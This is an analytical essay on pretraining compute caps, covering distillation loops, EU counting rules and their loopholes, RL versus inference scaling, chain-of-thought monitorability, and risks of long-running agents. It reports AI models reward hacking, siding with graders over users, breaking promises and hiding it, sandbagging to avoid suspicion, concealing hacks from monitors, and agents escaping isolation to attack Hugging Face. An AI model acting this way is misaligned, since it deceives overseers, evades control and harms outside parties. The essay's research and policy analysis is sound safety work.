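A pretraining cap would hold back ordinary users the most, and their individual tasks are mostly low in value and fairly harmless. It would do much less to restrain automated AI research or state hacking, two of the main safety concerns behind a cap. It would still delay the next base model for everyone, which is a real benefit if inference cannot reproduce the most dangerous abilities.

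### How the industry would change

Caputo considers what would happen to the industry if larger pretraining runs stopped producing better models. He calls this technical ceiling the "pretraining frontier". Some of his reasoning also applies to a legal cap, because in either case the leading companies can no longer pull ahead by training a larger base model.

He expects other companies to reach the frontier quickly. Leaders would need fewer of the scarce chips best suited to pretraining, and the cost of a frontier run would fall as chips improved. Researchers might leave established companies to start their own. A large company can justify investing billions in one developer when scaling laws make the return fairly predictable. If progress came from uncertain breakthroughs instead, investors might spread their money over many smaller firms, as venture capitalists do.

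A legal cap would make the largest permitted base model more affordable. At the prices used above and 35% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $155 million, compared with about $1.5 billion for 10^27. In Epoch AI's comparison, MiniMax spent $141 million on all its R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, so such companies could begin to consider a run at the cap. The best open-weight models are already close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates the lag at about four months since January 2026, though it has widened slightly.

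Caputo's expectation that chips would become easier to get looks much weaker now. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, even though its base models hardly improved in those years on the company's own measure of prediction loss. The company found other uses for the chips, and under a cap the leading developers would have even more reason to buy them for RL and inference.

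He acknowledges that the big companies would keep a significant advantage if chips for inference became the new scarce resource. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. A newcomer with 20,000 could train a model at the 10^26 cap in about five and a half months, if the chips ran at 35% of peak speed, but it could then perform only a small fraction as many tasks as the leaders. It would compete best in narrow fields where customers have few tasks and pay well for each.

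The same difference would affect competition between states. Caputo thought China might gain if progress stopped depending on compute, because US export controls on advanced chips would lose much of their force. A pretraining-only cap would have a more mixed effect. A country with few chips could run heavy inference for its security services and a few research groups. The cap would also stop its rivals from building a much larger base model. But the country would still lack the chips to offer the same quality of service to hundreds of millions of people.

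## Inference used inside training and the blurred edge of pretraining

The break-even calculation assumes that a developer runs the extra inference again for every task. A developer can also run it once, by having a model work at length on a set of problems and then training the model to give the resulting answers directly. The ability is then stored in the model's parameters, where the developer cannot easily withdraw it. Such training also makes it harder to say where pretraining ends.

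### From long reasoning to a direct answer

The developer first has the model use far more compute on each problem than most customers would pay for. A program, a second model or a person then picks out the good answers. Finally, the developer trains the same model or a new one to produce those answers without the long reasoning. This last step is a form of distillation. The RL loop described earlier also trains the model on good attempts, but it keeps the long reasoning.

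Nearly all the compute goes into the first step, generating the attempts. Suppose the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model makes 10 attempts at each of 10 million problems and writes 100,000 tokens per attempt. That is 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a fifth of its pretraining compute. The developer keeps the best attempt at each problem, cuts it down to a 1,000-token answer, and trains on the resulting 10^10 tokens. This training takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.3% of the total.

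At the chip price used in the previous section, generating the attempts would cost about $11 million. If the distilled model could then answer similar questions equally well in 1,000 tokens instead of 100,000, the compute saved would cover that cost after about 100 million answers. A service that handles a billion questions a day would reach that number in about two and a half hours. Distillation is therefore most valuable to mass services, which could not afford heavy inference for every user.

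It is unclear whether the short answers would be as good. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the essay written with Google DeepMind's policy staff, cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But its teacher did not reason at length, so the result is weak evidence that a model can learn to skip 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

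### Repeating the loop

If the distilled model is better than the one before it, the developer can run it with heavy inference and distil the results again. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification is the step that uses extra inference to make the model temporarily stronger.

Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It began as a randomly initialised network that estimated from a position which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. A search procedure called the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and the two together played much better than the network alone. This combined system played 25,000 games against itself. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games, and the next round started from the improved network.

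AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol within 36 hours of training, and within 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Training ran for 40 days and 29 million games, which implies about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes. The final program had an estimated Elo rating (the scale used in chess) of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. With the search switched off, the final network was still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

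Distillation had turned a random network into a professional-level player that needed no search. But search still added 2,130 rating points, which by the rating formula means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Even after more than a thousand rounds, nearly all of the program's lead over the best humans depended on inference during play. Ord explains in the earlier version of his essay, which Forethought published, that progress stopped when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's choices.

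A developer might start with a language model such as GPT-4o, use long reasoning to improve its answers, and train a successor to reach those answers without the long reasoning. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, which would be roughly one round of this process.

He is not at all sure the full process would work for language models. It might level off quickly, require a larger model at each round, or take years of engineering. It might also work only in mathematics and programming. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a bad move that the search favours tends to show up as a loss. But a developer distilling essays or business plans has to rely on someone's judgement of which ones are good, and repeated rounds could reinforce the judge's mistakes.

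### Why progress could be faster and harder to see

When a company uses heavy inference at deployment, outsiders can see the result because customers use the model, but inference during training can stay inside the company for many rounds. Ord expects a company could make its best model substantially more intelligent without anyone outside knowing. The public and policymakers would have no chance to try the model and change their minds about what rules they want, and its eventual release would be a more abrupt shock.

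He also thinks the loop might make transformative AI arrive sooner. A round could take much less time than the gap between major pretraining runs, and each round would start from a better model. He thinks this is arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities. If progress sped up in secret, governments could not tell whether they needed emergency measures. He therefore favours requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

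In October 2025, Ord noted that no company had visibly made the loop work for language models, and he counted this against the idea. This is fairly weak evidence, since he also argues that a company could keep such a success secret.

His claim that EU oversight begins only when a company places a model on the market also needs some qualification. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate its total training compute before the large pretraining run starts. If it expects to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service the company sells.

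Under these rules, the Commission would learn that a large model was coming, but not much about how capable it was. The notification must give the amount of compute and how it was estimated. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model that only generates training data for its successor might qualify for that exception, or it might count as essential to the product the successor becomes.

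### Four activities at the edge of pretraining

A cap on pretraining needs a definition of pretraining, and at least four common or plausible activities would test it.

| Activity | FLOP cap on pretraining | Loss cap | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data for pretraining | counts training on it, not generating it | counts any resulting fall in loss | count both, unless the data is public |
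| Intermediate stage before RL | depends on the definition | depends on when the test takes place | count it |
| Continued pretraining of an old model | counts earlier runs only if cumulative | counts the final result | count it, with a separate rule for other companies |
| RL on ordinary text | probably does not count it | misses most of the gain | count it |

Ord describes creating synthetic data by using reasoning models to write many proofs and programs, testing them, and adding the best to the pretraining data. A developer could also have a model draft and edit essays, or grade existing human text and discard the worst. Ord thinks synthetic data alone matters little for governance, because it mainly allows pretraining to keep growing. It would matter more under a FLOP cap, since the developer could no longer grow the run and would have to improve the data instead. Under a loss cap, that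 improvement would count only as far as it helped the model predict the test text. A large set of worked solutions might improve a model's reasoning more than its score on ordinary web pages.

Many developers now add a stage, often called mid-training, between the main pretraining run and RL. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of mathematics, code, long documents and worked reasoning. A FLOP cap on all next-token prediction would include this stage, but a cap on "the initial training run" would not. For the invented model, mid-training on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the RL run in the first section. Under a loss cap, the developer would want to take the official test before mid-training. Testing afterwards would be stricter but still imperfect, because specialised training can improve a model's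 target skills while doing little for its predictions elsewhere.

A loss cap works best against continued pretraining of an old model. Suppose a FLOP cap allows 10^25 FLOP per run. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, wait a few months, and then train it with another 9 × 10^24 FLOP on new text. Neither run would break the cap, but the model would have received 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A cumulative cap would prevent this if inspectors could trace the model's training history, which is difficult when one company starts from another's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Inspectors can run a loss test without knowing that history, because the test measures only the resulting model.

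The last activity uses RL to train a model on the kind of text used in pretraining. The developer hides the next word of an ordinary document, lets the model reason before it guesses, and rewards correct guesses. The goal is the same as in pretraining, but the method is RL, so a cap that defines pretraining by its method would not cover this training. A loss test before the RL stage would miss it completely. A test afterwards would probably miss much of it too, because the standard test doesn't let the model reason before it predicts.

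Compute limits this route, however. With eight attempts of 500 tokens at each hidden word, the invented model would use about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per word, roughly 5,000 times as much as ordinary pretraining uses per token. A developer would have enough compute to do this only for selected passages, such as the hard steps in a proof.

A regulator could avoid disputes about training stages by defining the restricted activity by its purpose. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to do this for a wider limit on the compute companies use to improve AI capabilities. They want a definition that reasonable experts would largely agree on and that still works when companies reframe their activities to escape it. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress. Such a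 definition would presumably cover all four activities in the table, but it would also cover ordinary RL, so the limit would no longer apply only to pretraining.

Even then, some inference would serve two purposes, because a company can answer a customer's question and later train on the conversation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of their compute use. Its sample account lists 19% of compute as serving customers and separately marks 2% of that share as work the company also trained on.

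### How the EU counts synthetic data and modifications

The EU's threshold covers every stage of training, so the European Commission does not need a precise boundary around pretraining. It defines the "large pre-training run" mainly to set when a model's lifecycle begins. Anything the same provider does to the model after that, including further pretraining and RL, counts as part of the same model and adds to the same total. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but they set out the interpretation it uses in enforcement, and they give 2 August 2026 as the date its power to impose fines took effect.

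The EU count includes discarded samples of private synthetic data, so the developer in the distillation example would have to count all 10 attempts at each problem. The model's total would rise from 9 × 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the threshold. If the developer counted only the compute for training on the selected answers, the total would hardly change.

Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because providers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. A developer could therefore exclude this compute from its total by publishing its synthetic data. Most companies would not want to give rivals such valuable data, but a state laboratory or a group of cooperating firms might be willing to publish it.

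The exemption for parent models in distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a developer starts with the invented model and runs five rounds of the loop, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP in each round to generate private data and 4 × 10^24 to train a fresh student. Each student's total would be 6 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold, although the whole chain would have used 3.9 × 10^25. If the developer instead kept training the same parameters, the total would pass the threshold in the first round, because the guidelines count the compute behind any parameters a model starts from. The Commission can still designate a strong student as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but a cap that copied only the counting rule would not include that power.

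The Commission set its one-third rule for modifications by other companies because it believes the original provider cannot foresee how such a large change would affect the risks. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifying company doesn't know how much compute was used to train it, the company uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold. In July 2025, the Commission thought few modifications would qualify, but seven months later Cursor's post-training of Composer 1.5 used well over a third of the original model's training compute.

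The rule determines who takes on a provider's duties, and it would work badly as a limit on total training. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, none would pass the one-third threshold, but the final model would have 2.2 times the compute of the original. To enforce a cap, regulators would have to add up the compute used across the whole chain and decide which company had used up the allowance.

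The guidelines also accept compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25. Under a cap, developers near the limit would have a reason to choose the lowest estimate. Synthetic data makes such estimates especially uncertain, because a company may generate a large dataset, use parts of it in several models, and have no obvious way to divide the compute among them.

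## Reinforcement learning and inference scaling compared on safety

A developer under a pretraining cap can put its freed compute into more RL or into running models for longer. More RL is arguably the more dangerous choice, because RL can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of what its developers intended, while a model that reasons at length leaves text that people can read. The evidence that RL can have this effect is now fairly strong. But the safety benefit of readable reasoning depends on conditions that a developer could easily break, and RL also teaches models to reason at length.

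### How training on a score goes wrong

The grader in RL checks a proxy for what the developer wants. In a programming task, the developer wants a working program, but the grader checks whether the program passes a set of tests. A model can pass by writing a correct program, but it may also be able to pass by editing the tests, skipping the hard ones, or writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. An imperfect grader gives these reward hacks the same score as a correct program.

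The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described how a badly specified reward can lead an agent to put collecting reward ahead of every other measure of success. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, which looked correct throughout training.

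Hard tasks make this worse, as the arithmetic of a training step shows. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a difficult programming problem. One attempt solves it honestly, three pass by a hack, and 12 fail. All four passing attempts have the same advantage, 0.75, so the training procedure strengthens the hack three times as much in total as the honest solution. On a harder problem, the model might never succeed honestly, and the hack would be the only successful behavior it could learn from.

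A developer that relies on RL also needs a constant supply of harder tasks. Each new kind of task needs a grader, and each grader may have flaws that nobody has noticed. A pretraining cap would therefore increase the number of graders a developer has to get right.

Kaplan says that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents involving AI models. This somewhat supports his worry about heavier use of RL under a cap, although he says only that this "may be" the more dangerous path. His caution seems right, because developers can repair a flawed environment once they find the flaw, and because models also learn to be helpful, honest and harmless during RL, as Kaplan notes. A cap that exempts RL would also leave developers free to do more of that training.

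### From one trick to a general aim

A model that has learned to skip difficult tests has a fairly narrow problem. A model that learned to work out what the grader checks in any task, and to aim for that, would be more worrying. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader might be a program that scores training attempts, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the finished model.

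RL can spread this tendency without rewarding it directly, because RL strengthens whatever tends to accompany high scores. Suppose 4 of a model's 16 attempts succeed, and in 6 attempts the written reasoning speculates about the grader. If 3 of those 6 succeed, their advantages add up to 3 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 1.5, which is positive, so training makes such speculation more common. If only 1 of the 4 successes and 3 of the 12 failures had contained it, the total would have been zero, and training would have made it neither more nor less common.

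*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a toy model, a simple table of action probabilities. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but the actions also had a trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The changes closely followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with success. A trait that none of the actions displayed could not spread. The toy model can't show how strong the effect is in a large language model.

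*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

For example, suppose a developer has 1,000 RL tasks whose graders all share one flaw. A trick that exploits the flaw earns reward on all 1,000, so the model gains little from learning anything more general. If the developer instead uses 100 kinds of task, with 10 tasks of each kind and a different grader flaw for each, any one trick earns reward on only 10 tasks, but working out what the grader checks still helps on all 1,000.

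Honest problem-solving, like reward-seeking, works across environments, so varied training should favor both. Variety does harm only to the extent that graders reward something other than good work. But the prediction matters for a pretraining cap because Ord expects models to lose breadth when developers rely on RL. A capped developer that wanted a broadly capable model would therefore have to build many different kinds of environment. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, this variety would strengthen the pressure toward reward-seeking even if the developer used no more RL compute than before.

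There is some evidence that reward hacking leads to wider misbehavior. Højmark and colleagues cite two studies, including one by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, for the finding that training on overt reward hacking makes models behave worse on prompts unlike those used in training. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that hacking no longer means defying its instructions. Højmark and colleagues say that this only partly solves the problem and that the model can still generalise in undesirable ways.

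### Later versions of o3 sided with the grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically unless the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such conflicts by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

The researchers had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, about an invented world. In one version, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code written in a certain style, while users prefer the opposite style. In the other version, the styles are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version, using about 20 million tokens per copy, and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that its documents linked to higher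 scores, the model was favoring the grader's scores over users' preferences.

Several features of the design rule out simpler explanations. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models responded, so the model had no behavior to imitate. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested. They always used two parties with opposing preferences. In early trials with only one party, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted that style.

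They checked the method on three models, one trained to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of the four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to having trained it from a model that already leaned toward the grader.

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one RL run, which trained only capabilities and included no safety training. For each version, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 programming evaluations.

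As RL continued, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Its choices changed much less when two of those other three parties conflicted with each other, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever was in the documents. The increase was clear against all three parties on two of the four main evaluations, and the evidence was mixed on the other two.

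The researchers also replaced the coding style with a choice about honesty. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either break the promise or leave a programming task unfinished. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
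|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. When its documents said that the grader rewards honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early version. A developer that tested only in settings where honesty obviously earns a good score could therefore conclude that RL had made the model more trustworthy.

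Even before training on the documents, the late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents about a task-focused grader therefore barely changed its behavior, while those about an honesty-focused grader changed it drastically. A second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late version recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it didn't use the forbidden tool. It promises not to use the tool, uses it anyway and does not tell the user.

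The method also gave higher scores to versions of two open-weight models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards than to the ordinary versions. In tests of one coding-style choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the version trained to hack. Learning specific hacks therefore seems to go along with a more general tendency to follow the grader's preferences, but the effect varies greatly in size between base models.

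These results come largely from programming tasks, and the o3 results come from a single RL run without the safety training that companies normally add before release. That training might reduce reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as an honest model, so training does not push it to change. Training against a particular bad behavior might only teach the model that graders penalize it in that setting. For the same reason, adding more varied tasks, the usual remedy when a model learns something unintended, may not help.

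Better pretraining may also contribute to reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect models with more situational awareness, meaning a better understanding of what they are and how developers train and test them, to discover reward-seeking more readily with the same amount of RL. Much of that understanding presumably comes from pretraining, so a cap might slow this cause of reward-seeking while companies increased the other, RL. The o3 experiment measured only the effect of more RL.

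### The case for reasoning that people can read

Running a trained model for longer doesn't teach it anything new about graders, and it can make the model's work easier to inspect. A model can perform only a limited number of computational steps for each token, so for longer calculations it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Part of a sufficiently complicated harmful plan should therefore appear in the chain of thought, where a person or another model can find it.

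In December 2025, OpenAI researchers tested how well a monitor could catch misbehavior. *Monitoring Monitorability* used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and scored it by multiplying the share of misbehavior it caught by the share of harmless behavior it cleared. A monitor that caught 90% of the misbehavior and cleared 95% of the harmless cases would score 0.855. One that flagged everything would score zero because it would clear none of the harmless cases.

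*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor and that reading them works better than watching only what a model does. In one example, from a system card that Højmark and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Someone who saw only that submission could easily have taken it for an honest attempt.

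These results suggest that replacing a larger base model with longer reasoning could make a system easier to supervise. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, provide further support by examining what makes supervision harder. The study, from OpenAI, uses two measures:

- No-CoT capability is how well the model solves problems when it writes no chain of thought (CoT). A model with more of this ability has less need to write down what it is doing.
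- CoT controllability is how well the model can control what appears in its chain of thought. A model with more of it might be able to keep incriminating reasoning out of the text.

A rise in either measure suggests that a model will be harder to monitor. Wang and colleagues found that lower pretraining loss and some changes of architecture improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. RL and training on model-generated data can increase its control over what it writes in the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues describe both measures as imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers build more intelligent systems.

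Suppose one model can work through 5 steps of a plan between written notes, and a model with a better pretrained base can manage 20. On a 20-step plan, the first model would have to write several notes that a monitor could read, but the second might write none. A cap on pretraining loss would hold back growth in the number of steps a model can do without notes, so reasoning could stay readable for longer even while models continued to improve by other means.

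draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and argues that every leading company should publish the relationship between its base models' perplexity and their time horizons without a chain of thought. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. OpenAI has already published this relationship for its own models. Similar data from other companies would let a regulator estimate how much unwritten reasoning a given loss cap would prevent.

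The benefit would be less certain under a FLOP cap, because better algorithms would keep lowering the loss developers could reach. Neither kind of cap would necessarily stop developers from changing architectures. draganover points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token, which allows more computation between written words.

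A cap would make distillation more attractive to mass services. This could also undermine the benefit, because distillation deliberately trains a model to answer without writing out its reasoning. The attempts behind each distilled answer might be readable, but only the developer would have them, and a monitor watching the distilled model would see little more than the answer.

### When the text does not show what drives the answer

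A chain of thought can be clear and still misleading, because a model could write a complete and convincing argument for an answer it reached for some other reason. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. It treats faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, as a separate property that needs its own tests.

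Anthropic's tests provide direct evidence that models take account of graders without writing about them. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8 cited by Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled RL episodes. These signs appeared even when neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished easier-to-hack environments from harder ones, and that the distinction grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

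The o3 experiments also support this. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at satisfying the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model did so without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

RL could make this problem worse. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that scaling up RL further might cause models' written reasoning to drift away from language people can read. Pretraining teaches a model to write like a person, but RL that scores only the final answer doesn't directly reward it for keeping its reasoning readable.

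The danger is greater if the developer also scores the reasoning, since a model can then earn a higher reward by hiding its hacks. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any product, in which the grader could see the model's thoughts. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model left out of its written reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

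In a comparable run where the grader could not see the chain of thought, the amount the model wrote about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the model stopped writing about hacking because the grader could see its chain of thought, not because of RL alone. A developer can therefore avoid much of the damage by hiding the chain of thought from the grader.

A developer using reinforcement learning probably cannot avoid putting some pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that the same parameters help produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the model to write answers that look good may also change its written reasoning. A developer may also use a monitor to find reward hacks and then fix the environments that allowed them. Over many training runs, this could leave mainly the hacks that the monitor misses.

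The evidence so far on whether RL gives models more control over their reasoning is inconsistent, so it would be unwise to assume that RL always affects control in the same direction. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that control decreased quickly with more post-training and with longer thinking, which was good news for monitoring. Control increased with model size, but less so among the largest models. Eight months later, Wang and colleagues found that RL can increase control. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on the tasks and training methods, and Cheng notes that even weaker Gemini models tend to have more control than OpenAI's.

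Developers can also use post-training to make a model's reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an additional training stage that rewards the model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model does not learn to fool one. The method improved monitoring in all three models they tried it on. The reasoning of one had become harder to monitor after training that compressed it, another after training against a monitor, and the third after training on synthetic documents. A pretraining-only cap would leave companies free to adopt such methods but give them no additional reason to do so.

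Oversight is becoming harder more generally. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### How far the two routes can be separated

The main objection to comparing RL and inference as alternatives is that RL makes long reasoning useful. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly turn a base model into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on long chains of thought and then applying RL to tasks with checkable answers. Without such training, a model gains much less from being allowed to write 100,000 tokens. If Ord is right that most of the benefit of RL comes through longer reasoning, then a company that spends more on RL is mostly improving its models' ability to make good use of inference.

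OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length, and the model's chains of thought were readable enough for researchers to follow its decision to break a promise. The same training run also made o3 more responsive to its grader. Companies do not normally make models that reason readably without also seeking reward, so a regulator could not count on a cap to produce them.

Suppose a cap on pretraining frees 10^25 FLOP at each of two companies with identical reasoning models. One company spends the compute on further RL, which changes its model and may make it more reward-seeking. The other lets its existing model think for longer. That model keeps whatever faults it has, but the extra inference does not train new ones into it, and its longer chains of thought are probably easier to monitor.

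How long the second company could continue this way depends on how far more inference can improve a fixed model. Tillman reports that some models now benefit from far more compute than they used on any training task, which suggests that this range is growing. Once the gains level off, the company would need more RL to extend them. It would also be competing with the first company, whose model would be improving in the meantime, and a pretraining-only cap would not discourage the second company from scaling up RL too.

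A rule that treated reinforcement learning (RL) and inference scaling differently could not rely on how companies use their chips because, to an outsider, generating RL attempts looks very much like serving customers. Inspectors would have to find out whether the developer later used the output to change a model's parameters.

Whether a capped world would be safer than an uncapped one also depends on how a model with a strong base and light RL compares with an equally capable model with a weaker base and heavy RL. Neither main study makes this comparison. Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of RL in a single training run, so they showed how additional RL changed that model, but not whether a stronger base model with less RL would have been better. Wang and colleagues examined both pretraining and RL, but they measured how easily people could monitor a model, not whether it was seeking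 reward. A direct test of Kaplan's worry would measure both reward-seeking and ease of monitoring in the two equally capable models.

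## Misalignment in long-running agents

Running a model for longer gives its existing faults more chances to cause harm, although it does not train new faults into the model. A company that responded to a pretraining cap by running its models for longer would therefore face risks that short tests might never reveal.

An agent working for a day may take thousands of actions, whereas a chatbot gives one answer. The agent can meet situations its training never covered, such as a target machine that shuts down halfway through the job. Because it carries notes and summaries of its earlier work from step to step, an early mistake can affect everything it does later. It may also pick up aims from other agents. If it has real tools, such as a command line and working passwords, it can harm people outside the company.

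In about 0.025% of the RL episodes that trained Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the websites and programs around it were simulated. They were, so nobody was harmed, but the same excuse could lead to harm after deployment if the model mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

### The risk added by each step

Suppose each step has a probability p of a serious departure, meaning a harmful action that nobody authorised. If the steps are independent, the formula for repeated attempts at a problem also gives the probability of at least one departure in n steps:

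1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10^-5, the risk is about 1% over 1,000 steps, 10% over 10,000 and 63% over 100,000. To keep the risk of a 100,000-step run at 1%, a developer would have to reduce p to about 10^-7. The formula also applies to groups of agents, since 1,000 agents taking 100 steps each make 100,000 steps in total.

If a capped developer made up for a weaker base model by having it take ten times as many actions per task, the risk per task would rise about tenfold, as long as that risk stayed small. Thinking for longer before each action would not increase the number of actions in the same way.

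The steps are probably not independent, and the formula can err in either direction. It overstates the share of runs that go wrong if the risk is concentrated in a few runs. Suppose 99 runs in 100 carry no risk, and the other has an impossible task that raises p to 10^-3. The average risk per step is still 10^-5, but only about 1% of 100,000-step runs would contain a departure, instead of the 63% the formula gives. Each of those runs would contain about 100 departures.

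The formula understates the danger if p rises during a run, for example because an agent that has broken one rule finds it easier to justify breaking the next. Suppose p starts at 10^-6 and doubles every 10,000 steps. A test of the first 10,000 steps would show a risk of 1%, which the formula would extrapolate to 10% over 100,000 steps, but the true risk would be above 99.9%.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

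In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but some agents left messages for one another through a shared internal service and then got onto the internet.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored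 secrets. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving them. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the grader to also check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

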